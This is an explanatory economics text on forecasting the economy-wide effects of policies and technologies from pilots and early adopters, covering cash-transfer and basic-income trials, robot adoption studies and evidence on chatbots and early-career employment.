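Some markets are too integrated to divide into areas, but their prices are easy to observe. Munro and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2025) developed a method for these markets. It accounts for responses to price, which an ordinary trial doesn't measure.

Researchers need to know who received the treatment, each person's outcome, and how much each person buys and sells of every good whose price the treatment might change. They must also vary prices slightly at random, for instance by giving some buyers and sellers a 1% to 2% discount or bonus and charging others a fee of the same size. The average price hardly changes, so the market works as usual, and researchers can use the random differences to measure how strongly people respond to price. Online marketplaces already run such experiments with coupons and bonuses.

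Suppose translators on a freelance platform each sell ten pages a day at $10 a page, and an AI tool lets them finish three more. These numbers are invented. The steps are:

1. The trial shows that a translator with the tool earns $30 more a day at the current price.
2. If everyone has the tool, there are three extra pages per translator to sell. The random price changes show that buyers order 1.2 more pages per translator for each dollar the price falls, so the price must fall by $2.50.
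3. Each dollar off the price costs a translator who sells ten pages $10 a day, so the fall costs her $25.
4. The estimated effect of giving everyone the tool is 30 − 25, a gain of $5 a day.

In this example, each translator with the tool sells 13 pages at $7.50 and earns $97.50 a day, a loss of $2.50 from the original $100. The method went wrong because it used small changes measured near a price of $10 to predict the effect of a 25% fall. If half the translators had already had the tool during the trial, the price would have been $8.75, and the same steps would have correctly given a loss of $2.50. The method estimates the effect of treating a few more people than the trial did, so it predicts a full rollout better if the trial has already treated a large part of the market.

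Munro and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, nobody can use data from one connected market to estimate the effect of treating everyone, because that means predicting behaviour at prices far from any in the experiment. Larger random price changes would help, but they would also disrupt the market and annoy the people in it.

They tested the method on simulated data based on the Philippine villages, where they knew the right answer. The direct effect of the cash on young children's height was 0.32 standard deviations, but the rise in egg prices reduced this by 0.13, or about two fifths, leaving 0.19. An ordinary trial would therefore have overstated the net effect by about 70%. Across 1,000 simulated trials with 2,000 households each, the method's average estimates were almost exactly right, but individual trials were much noisier. The standard deviation of the estimated price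 response was 0.08, so a typical trial of that size would not have found a response significantly different from zero.

The method counts only effects that pass through prices, so it can't handle treatments that spread between friends or colleagues. It assumes many small buyers and sellers, so it doesn't suit a market that a few large firms dominate. It also doesn't cover markets that match people to places without a price, such as school admissions. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) extended the approach to some of these markets, where an applicant or bidder succeeds by passing a cutoff. Munro re-runs the market's allocation rule on data from a single round, with adjusted weights, to estimate how the cutoffs would move if more people had the treatment. In his application, too, the spillovers made the treatment less effective.

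Freelance platforms are among the best places to measure how AI tools affect prices, because they record every sale and can vary their fees at random. But a platform has data only on the clients who still use it. If clients start using an AI model to translate their own documents, demand for translators falls regardless of how many translators have the tool, and an experiment on the platform would not measure that loss.

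## Forecasting a universal income from cash-transfer pilots

A universal basic income is a regular payment to every adult, with no conditions on work or spending. Supporters often propose it as an answer to automation, because people who lose their jobs to machines would still have money to live on. One common American version is $1,000 a month, the amount Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign. A forecaster would need to predict how work, prices and output would change if a whole country paid this permanently and funded it through taxes. No rich country has tried that, so the evidence comes mostly from pilots, most of which were not funded by the recipients' own taxes.

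The effects of a universal income depend partly on how it is funded. Suppose a country has two workers, who earn $20,000 and $80,000, and the government pays each of them $10,000, funded by a new 20% tax on earnings. The poorer worker is $6,000 better off, the richer one is $6,000 worse off, and the country as a whole is no richer. Both keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar they earn. A pilot that gave them $10,000 each from a donor would measure how they behave when they have more money, but it would not change how much they keep of each extra dollar. If the tax led both to work 5% less, the government would have to raise it to about 21% to cover the same payments.

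### The Kenyan cash experiment

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, worked with economists on a very large experiment in Siaya County, a rural part of western Kenya, between 2014 and 2017. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, wanted to know what the money did to the whole local economy as well as to the people who received it. (One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board.)

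The experiment covered 653 villages of about 100 households each and used a version of the randomised saturation design. Egger and colleagues sorted neighbouring villages into 68 groups and randomly chose 33 of the groups. They gave money to two thirds of the villages in those groups and one third in the other 35, again choosing the villages at random. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received about $1,000 by mobile phone in three payments over eight months. Roughly one household in three qualified, and over 10,500 received the money. Payments in the peak 12 months exceeded 15% of the treated villages' GDP.

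About 18 months after the payments began, recipients and households that received nothing were both spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. The non-recipients' extra income came mostly from wages, because local businesses were selling more and paying their workers more. They had not borrowed, run down their savings or received gifts from neighbours to pay for the extra spending. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even in the months when the most money arrived.

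A simpler design would have missed much of this. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so the money crossed village boundaries easily. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in villages that didn't. When Egger and colleagues simply compared businesses in the two sets of villages, they found no significant difference in revenue.

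### Where a multiplier of 2.5 comes from

Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar GiveDirectly gave out raised total local output by about $2.50 over 29 months, after adjusting for inflation. This ratio of added output to money given out is called the transfer multiplier. They got 2.58 using data on what people spent and 2.47 using separate data on what people earned.

The arithmetic behind a multiplier is a chain of spending. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months. Up to a fifth of that paid for goods from outside the area, which left about 76 cents as income for local shopkeepers, millers and labourers. If these people also spend 76 cents of each dollar locally, and so do the people they pay, the rounds add up:

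> 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

The total is very sensitive to the share that people spend locally. It would be 1.5 if the share were 0.6, and 1 if the share were 0.5.

The multiplier estimate of 2.5 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.39 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 5. Egger and colleagues surveyed few households in the first months, when recipients probably spent the most. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the estimate to 2.07 when calculated from spending and 1.44 when calculated from income. The evidence that neighbours gained is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of the multiplier.

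Egger and colleagues think so much extra demand didn't push up prices, as it normally would, because local businesses had idle capacity. The average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, and 69% of these businesses had a single worker. A village miller, for example, has to own a whole machine and stay near it all day whether ten people bring grain or twenty, so he can serve more customers at little extra cost without raising his price. This explanation is plausible, since businesses sold much more while investing hardly any more, but Egger and colleagues did not measure idle capacity directly.

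The other condition was that the money came from donors outside the area. Nobody in Siaya paid or expected to pay higher taxes to fund the program. The transfers totaled less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so the central bank had no reason to react.

### Why the multiplier does not carry over to a national scheme

A universal income funded by taxes takes money out of the economy as well as putting it in. If recipients spend 76 cents of each dollar locally, as in Kenya, and taxpayers would have spent 50 cents of each dollar they lose, the first round of spending adds only 26 cents. Even if every later round works as before, the multiplier is 0.26 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.1 instead of 3.2. If taxpayers would have spent the same share locally as recipients do, the multiplier is zero. Both results leave out any fall in work caused by the higher tax.

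Idle capacity can meet only so much extra demand. A miller who is busy for two hours a day can double his output, but he can't keep doubling it. *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2022) estimates that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost 18% of GDP a year. The United States would also start with less idle capacity. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds that American firms use more than 20% more of their capacity than firms in Nigeria or Sierra Leone.

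The Kenyan villages could also buy goods from places that had received no money. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, treat this trade as a rival explanation for the stable prices. Each explanation implies a different limit on expansion. If idle capacity kept prices down, giving each village too much could raise them. If outside trade kept prices down, paying too many villages at once could raise them, because the villages would all be trying to buy from the same suppliers. A national scheme runs into both limits, though a country can still import from abroad.

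Egger and colleagues expect smaller multipliers in cities, which have more customers and better transport. They also warn that a government that printed money to fund the transfers would probably cause more inflation than foreign donors did.

### Prices in Mexican villages

Prices may not stay stable even in a rural pilot with outside money. In the early 2000s the Mexican government tested a food programme for poor villages, giving some villages monthly boxes of food, some cash of similar value, and some nothing. The trial covered 208 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*. The payments were small, about $20 a month per household, but on average 89% of households in a village qualified.

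*The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) found no detectable rise in average prices where people received cash. Boxes of food lowered the prices of the foods in them by about 4%, because they added to the supply as well as to people's incomes. In the less developed half of the villages, cash raised food prices by 1.5%. These villages were poorer, smaller and more remote, with fewer competing shops and weaker links to outside markets. The estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the evidence from the Philippine egg market, where remote shops could not restock quickly.

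In those poorer villages, the cash raised total income by about 10%, so prices rose by about 0.15% for each 1% of extra income. Applying that ratio to Siaya, where the payments were worth 15% of GDP in treated villages and the villages between them received nothing, would have given a forecast of perhaps 1% to 2% inflation. Measured inflation was 0.1% on average and about 0.4% in the peak month. The forecast would have been several times too high even though both results come from poor rural villages.

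### American pilots

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government ran four trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. If the guarantee is $10,000 and the reduction is 50 cents per dollar, a family earning $8,000 receives $6,000. The reduction works like a tax on earnings, which these trials tested and most later pilots did not. The guarantee and the rate of reduction varied between families.

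The economist Philip Robins summarised the results in 1985. Husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. The payments also gave families a reason to hide earnings, so work may have fallen less than they reported. Researchers in two of the cities, Seattle and Denver, said the payments had increased divorce, but others later disputed this.

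These figures now look less reliable. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports a re-analysis, based on newly digitised records, that contradicts the accepted account of work hours, divorce and happiness. Forecasters should probably not base a national estimate on the older figures.

These trials were also short, and most families knew the payments would stop after three to five years. A family paid for three years gains much less over its lifetime than one paid forever, so it has less reason to work less. But a temporary cut in the reward for work also encourages families to take time off while they lose little income by doing so, and to work more afterwards. These effects bias the results in opposite directions, and a short trial can't separate them.

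The OpenResearch trial is a cleaner test of an unconditional payment. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published the first results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised them in September 2025. Not counting the transfers, recipients' income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the control group. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in transfers than the control group, so their other income fell by about 18 cents for each extra dollar.

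Digital Government Hub's *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a summary that may predate the revision, reports that recipients' work fell by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week and their labour-force participation by about 2 percentage points. They didn't replace the lost work with other productive activity, such as finishing a degree. Their well-being was higher than the control group's in the first year, then returned to the same level.

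The money did change how families lived. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that measured household spending rose by at least $300 a month, mostly on basics such as housing and food. That is about a third of the extra money, whereas Kenyan recipients spent 93 cents per dollar. Surveys miss some spending, so the true share is probably higher, but if it were a third, the multiplier formula would give less than 0.5.

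Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence, rates the trial's design as high quality. At the start, 58% of participants had jobs and 57% were parents. Reweighting the participants to resemble the national population would not produce a national forecast, because the trial included no high earners, who would pay much of the tax to fund a universal income.

Many smaller American pilots seem to have had better employment results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

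Most of these trials were small. With 100 people in each group and about half of them employed, the estimated effect on employment has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a trial the size of OpenResearch's. Averaging many small trials reduces that error, but it doesn't correct flaws they share, such as unemployed people in the control group no longer answering surveys. The OpenResearch estimate is a better starting point for predicting the effect of an untaxed $1,000 a month on low-income Americans.

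### Longer payments and a whole state

Cash programmes in poorer countries have had more encouraging results. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reprints the abstract of a study that pooled 115 evaluations of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the payments increased how much people worked, as well as their income, spending and assets. The most likely reason is that many poor households there have profitable work they could do if they could afford a sewing machine or goods to sell, whereas low-income Americans are rarely out of work because they lack $1,000.

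GiveDirectly's long-term basic income trial in Kenya tests whether the duration of payments matters. Adults in 44 villages receive about $22.50 a month for twelve years. In 80 other villages the same monthly payment lasted two years, 71 villages received the two years' money as a lump sum, and 100 received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors reported in 2023 that, after about two years, people in the paid villages were working no less overall, but many had moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. Businesses grew more in the twelve-year and lump-sum villages than in the two-year ones. By then the two monthly groups had received the same amount of money, so the difference between them came from what people expected. People promised twelve years of payments often pooled their money in savings clubs to make larger investments.

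A short pilot in a poor country can understate the gains from a permanent income, and one in the United States may understate the fall in work. Daruich and Fernández use a model to estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for life would cut working hours about four and a half times as much as the same annual payment for four years. The ratio is probably smaller for poor households, because they can't easily spread a few years' money over a lifetime and so cut their hours more while the payments last.

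Alaska comes closest to a permanent payment for everyone. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states chosen to match it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people employed and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time.

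Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaska's dividend leads some people to work less, but that residents also spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. A trial that paid a few scattered Alaskans would have measured only the first effect. But the dividend is only a twelfth to a sixth of a universal income of $12,000 a year, and it requires no tax on wages. Any estimate from a single state also depends on how well the comparison states represent it.

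| Programme | Duration | Source of money | Coverage | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan one-off transfers | Three payments over 8 months | Donors | Poor households in half of 653 villages | One rural county |
| Mexican food programme | Monthly, studied for up to 22 months | Government | 89% of households in treated villages | Poor rural villages |
| US negative income tax trials | 3 to 5 years for most families | Government | Scattered low-income families | Several cities and rural areas |
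| OpenResearch trial | 3 years | Mostly private donors | 1,000 scattered low-income people | Texas and Illinois |
| Kenyan basic income trial | 2 or 12 years, or a lump sum | Donors | All adults in treated villages | Rural villages |
| Alaska's dividend | Every year since 1982 | Oil revenue | Nearly all residents | A whole state |
| The policy to forecast | Permanent | Taxes on residents | All adults | A whole country |

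No other programme in the table matches the last one on funding. The Mexican and negative income tax programmes used public money, but participating families did not pay higher taxes to fund them.

### Predicting a policy nobody has tried

Economists who need to predict the effects of an untested policy often build a structural model, which describes the choices people face and what they want, and use data to estimate how much each consideration matters to them. They can then change the choices in the model and calculate what people would do. They can check the model against a trial if they didn't use the trial's results to build it.

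In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin predicted the effect of PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid rural families to keep their children in school. They used households that had not received the payments to build a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They could predict the payments' effect from these households because sending a child to school already cost a family the wage the child could have earned.

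In a simplified example with invented numbers, a family earns 100 pesos a week and its child could earn another 30. A grant of 10 for attending school would leave the family with 110 pesos if the child attends and 130 if the child works. A family that earns 110 and whose child could earn 20 has the same choice without a grant. So school attendance among families like the second predicts what the first will do when it is offered the grant.

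Todd and Wolpin's predictions agreed fairly well with the results of the randomised trial. They then used the model to study policies that nobody had tested, which the trial alone could not do. They found that moving money from the early school years, when nearly every child attended anyway, to later ones would raise schooling by more at a similar cost.

Walker and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole local economy. Their model of the Kenyan villages assumes that a business can't hire half a worker or buy half a mill, so small businesses in quiet places are often idle. Before estimating the model, they publicly registered its structure, the data it would have to match and the predictions they would check. They then simulated the cash experiment and got a multiplier of 1.5 and inflation of 1.3%. The multiplier was well within the wide range around the experiment's estimate of 2.5, but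 the simulated inflation was higher than Egger and colleagues had measured.

In further simulations of more town-like conditions, multipliers were smaller and inflation was higher. Larger transfers also had somewhat smaller multipliers. Walker and colleagues estimated that simply comparing paid and unpaid households would understate the programme's effect on incomes by about 40%, and that even methods that account for nearby transfers may miss 20%, because some gains reached the whole study area.

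A stricter check is under way in Malawi. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026), an article for an advocacy network, describes a GiveDirectly programme there that is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. Kim and VanVuren's model, built with data collected at the start of a GiveDirectly experiment in Malawi, predicted a multiplier of 1.83. The final survey will also help show why prices stay low. Local incomes should rise nearly as much as spending if businesses are using idle capacity, but much less than spending if shops are restocking from elsewhere.

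### Adding the taxes

Daruich and Fernández built a model of the American economy to forecast the effects of a tax-financed universal income. People in the model choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, how much to invest in their children's skills and how much money to pass on to them. Wages and interest rates adjust. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars and raises the tax on wages each period to cover the cost.

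In the long run, GDP is 19.9% lower. About half of the fall comes from people saving less, which shrinks the capital stock, and the rest from people working less and having fewer skills. The average tax rate on an extra dollar of wages rises by 29 percentage points at first and by about 35 in the long run. The variance of after-tax income, a measure of inequality, falls by half.

Daruich and Fernández added the parts of the policy one at a time to see why the forecast is so much worse than the pilots' results. The welfare figures in the table give the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would make people equally well off.

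| Who receives the income and who pays | Hours worked | Investment in children's skills | Welfare of current adults | Welfare of their children or later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generation, no new tax | −9.6% | +6.7% | +27.3% | +8.4% |
| One generation, which pays for it in tax | −17.1% | −3.2% | −4.0% | −5.7% |
| Everyone, permanently, with wages and interest rates fixed | −20.4% | −14.2% | −7.4% | −28.6% |
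| Everyone, permanently, with wages and interest rates adjusting | −21.3% | −11.5% | −6.0% | −22.3% |

A pilot resembles the top row, where recipients work somewhat less, spend more on their children and are better off. This is broadly what happened in the OpenResearch trial. In the second row, the same generation pays for its own universal income and is worse off. Changes in wages and interest rates slightly reduce the losses here, although they caused serious problems for forecasts of tuition subsidies. Most of the gap between pilot and forecast comes from the tax and from its effects building up over generations.

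Daruich and Fernández checked the model against evidence on how people respond to money. Simulated adults who won lottery prizes cut their yearly earnings by $1.92 to $2.20 for every $100 won, compared with $2.34 among real American winners and $1.31 among Swedish ones. The model also reproduced the effect of tax credits for low-income parents on children's test scores. These are good checks on the top row of the table, because lottery winners and parents with tax credits did not have to pay for the money they received. Nobody has comparable evidence on how people would respond to a 30-point tax increase, and that response matters most in the other rows.

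The losses also depend on the model's assumptions. They shrink if people respond less to changes in their take-home pay. When Daruich and Fernández held the country's capital stock fixed, current adults gained 2.4% and later generations lost only 4.2%. When they paid for the income by taxing consumption instead of wages, the average person in every generation gained. They found that this gain came from relying less on wage taxes, and that the payment itself reduced it. They also cite two other models in which a similar income, paid for by consumption taxes, makes people better off in the long run. Those models leave out parents' investment in their children.

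A forecaster can be fairly confident that an untaxed pilot overstates the benefits of a tax-financed income in a rich country. The 20% fall in GDP is far less certain and applies to one way of raising the money.

Daruich and Fernández also set up their model to match the American economy of about 2000. When they raised the risk of losing work and how much wages fluctuate to levels that studies of automation suggest, the losses shrank but remained sizeable. But automation on the scale that many supporters of a basic income expect could also move a large part of national income from wages to the owners of machines. A tax on wages would then raise less money, and a tax on profits or consumption would raise more. A forecast for that economy would have to model the automation along with the basic income.

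## Forecasting jobs from the first firms and regions to automate

For most automation, the closest thing to a pilot is the record of the firms that automated first. Factories started buying industrial robots, for example, before anyone had run a randomised trial of them. A forecaster can compare hiring at the early firms with hiring at firms that held back, and the record covers real jobs over several years, which few trials do. But the comparison can mislead, because the early firms chose to automate rather than being assigned at random, and they compete with the firms in the comparison group.

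Either of two problems can make a technology that destroys jobs overall look as if it creates them in the first firms to adopt it. A firm that expects to sell more has a good reason to buy machines, but it might have hired more people even without them. A firm whose machines cut its costs can also win customers from its rivals and hire staff while the rivals lay people off.

### Robots in French factories

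In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but those firms employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Among firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales, 13% bought robots, compared with almost none of the smallest fifth.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms that bought robots with other firms in the same industry, adjusting for location and for size and productivity in 2010. Over the five years, total hours of work grew by 10.9% more at the buyers. Their value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew by about 20% more, and workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points. A forecaster who looked at these firms alone would predict that robots raise factory employment.

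Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at the rivals of firms that bought robots. French firms often sell in several industries, so two firms with the same main business can face different amounts of competition from robot users. When the share of a firm's market held by robot-using competitors rose by 10 points, its employment fell by 2.5%. Combining the gains and losses, they estimated that an industry's employment fell by 1.6% for a 20-point rise in robot adoption, which was about the average. A summary on Robohub, a robotics news site, gives 3.2% for the same rise. Both figures are declines, whereas employment rose at the firms that bought robots.

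A hypothetical industry employs 1,000 people, 200 of them at firms that buy robots. Those firms expand by 10% and add 20 jobs, while the other firms shrink by 4% and lose 32, so the industry loses 12 jobs. Comparing the two groups would nevertheless suggest that robots raise employment growth by 14 percentage points, because the comparison counts the rivals' losses as part of the benefit.

Selection probably affects these estimates too. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for what they could measure, but a firm with a popular new product may buy robots to make more of it, and its rivals would have lost customers to that product even without the robots. The study is therefore better evidence that early adopters' growth poorly predicts an industry's employment than of exactly how many jobs the rivals lost to robots.

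### American regions

Comparing regions instead of firms solves part of the problem, because a region's total already includes jobs that one local firm takes from another. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas where most people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the advances in robotics in each one. A zone full of car factories would count as heavily exposed whether or not its firms were doing well, which reduces the selection problem. The most exposed zones had also followed the same trends as other zones before 1990.

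Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of adults work, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670 adults, so the estimate implies a loss of a little over three jobs per robot. The first version of the study, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points. The top of that range is about 5.6 jobs per robot, the figure reported for a local labour market.

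Other studies found smaller losses or none. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, whose work Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo cite, found that German regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but not jobs overall. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots reduced employment only among unskilled workers. But Philippe Aghion and co-authors found regional job losses in France.

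These results may all be right for their own countries. German manufacturers export a lot, so those that adopted robots may have taken some of their new sales from factories abroad. A study of German regions would count the jobs gained there but not those lost abroad. A forecaster for a country that adopts late should perhaps worry more about losing sales and jobs to countries that automated earlier.

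### The missing intercept

Robots can also affect every region at once. If they make cars cheaper, people in towns without a car factory have more money to spend on other things, which supports jobs there. If lower prices lead the central bank to cut interest rates, rates fall everywhere in the country. These effects are part of the missing intercept, so a comparison of regions leaves them out.

*From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of economics lecture slides, sets out the problem in an equation that also works for just two regions, A and B:

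> change in A's employment = β × (A's robots) + γ × (average robots in the two regions)
>
> change in B's employment = β × (B's robots) + γ × (average robots in the two regions)

Here β is the effect of a region's own robots, and γ is the effect that robots anywhere have on every region. The γ term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when an economist subtracts one from the other:

> A's change − B's change = β × (A's robots − B's robots)

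The comparison therefore gives β. But if both regions add one robot per thousand workers, employment in each changes by β + γ, which is the sum a national forecaster needs.

Suppose β is −0.4 points, region A installs two robots per thousand workers, and region B installs none. The table shows the change in each region's employment rate, in percentage points, for three invented values of γ.

| γ | Region A | Region B | Gap between them | National average |
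|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

An economist comparing the regions would find a gap of −0.8 in every row and estimate a loss of 0.4 points per robot. That estimate is correct for the whole country only in the middle row. In the top row, cheaper goods create enough jobs everywhere to outweigh the losses. In the bottom row, people who lose their jobs in A might move to B and compete for work there.

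The name comes from the statistical method economists use to compare regions over time. They usually give each year its own intercept, a constant that applies to every region, and this constant absorbs the γ term. In a well-known estimate, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to import competition. They scaled up a regional estimate by the country's total increase in Chinese imports, a step that is valid only under strong assumptions, according to the slides.

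### Recovering it for changes in spending

Economists can sometimes estimate the missing part from a different source. Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, shows how to do this for policies that change how much people want to spend, such as the cheques the US government sent to households in 2008. Comparing households shows how much more people spent when they got a cheque. It doesn't show what that spending did to prices, wages and interest rates for everyone. Wolf's idea is that the economy should respond to extra household spending in much the same way as to extra government purchases, and economists have studied government purchases for decades:

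> total change in consumption = direct change in household spending + change in consumption after an equal rise in government purchases

Suppose the cheques directly lead households to spend $50 billion more. If the government bought an extra $50 billion of goods and total output rose by the same amount, private spending would not have changed, so the second term would be zero and the total effect of the cheques would be $50 billion. If output rose by only $30 billion, the purchases would have displaced $20 billion of private spending. If all of that was consumption, the cheques would raise consumption by only $30 billion.

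The government purchases must follow the same path over time as the household spending, lead to the same future taxes and happen in similar economic conditions. Wolf also has to assume that households and the government buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and that both policies affect people's willingness to work in the same way. For the 2008 cheques, he argues that comparable purchases raised output by about a dollar for each dollar spent, so the household comparison was close to the full effect. When the assumptions fail, his method usually overestimates the effect, so he advises treating the result as an upper limit.

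The method is much harder to apply to a new technology. A cheque and a government purchase both affect the economy by raising demand for goods. A robot also changes how much a factory can produce and how many workers it would hire at a given wage, which no ordinary government purchase does.

Wolf runs into a milder form of this problem when he extends the method to tax breaks for business investment. New machines add to demand when firms buy them, but later they also add to output, raise firms' demand for labour and generate dividends for people who may not be the ones paying the tax. To keep the method working, Wolf assumes that households are all alike and face no income risk of their own, that labour supply is perfectly flexible, and that the central bank doesn't react to higher output. Someone forecasting how automation will affect jobs and wages can't assume these things, because they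 are much of what the forecast is about. They would need a full model of how prices and wages respond, and any errors in that model would carry over into the forecast.

### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The best-measured comparison of early AI adopters comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers with the national statistics office in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including software development, customer support, marketing, accounting, law, clerical work and teaching. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2024, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

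About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93% where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained their staff. Similar firms often made different choices. Among workers in the same occupation, measurable traits such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbots. Selection bias therefore looks like less of a problem here than it was with French robots.

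Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users without encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. Official records showed that both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Someone with only a 2024 survey could easily have credited chatbots with a 9% pay rise.

Humlum and Vestergaard instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after a certain date. Users' earnings and hours changed no more than those of non-users. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect on its own, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

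Work changed in other ways. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, spotting homework written by AI. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to change the average.

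The survey reached people who were working in these occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job and left. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard used the official records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who had since left. These workers' hours had changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

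Early-career employment fell in several of the occupations, including software development, customer support, legal work and marketing. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall there of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the total fall.

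That limit assumes that one firm's chatbots don't affect hiring at other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard discuss such spillovers (the "missing intercept") and give several reasons to think they are small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. This is good evidence, since the share would have fallen if adopters had been taking work from rivals and cutting jobs overall. In Humlum and Vestergaard's model of the labour market, adopters affect other firms' workers only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. Also, 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

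The last two reasons are weaker. If clients start using a chatbot to write their own contracts, law firms lose work whether or not they use chatbots themselves. Employers may also hire fewer graduates because they *expect* AI to do the work soon, and the survey would have missed the lost earnings of graduates whom nobody hired.

### Early-career jobs in the United States

American payroll records show a larger change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with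 the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

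Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as facts about employment, not estimates of what AI caused, and they report several reasons for doubt:

- Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap in young people's employment growth is 18 points. It halves to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be replacing exactly what graduates learn.
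- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones has dropped about 30 points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, which is not significantly different from zero. The payroll sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations.

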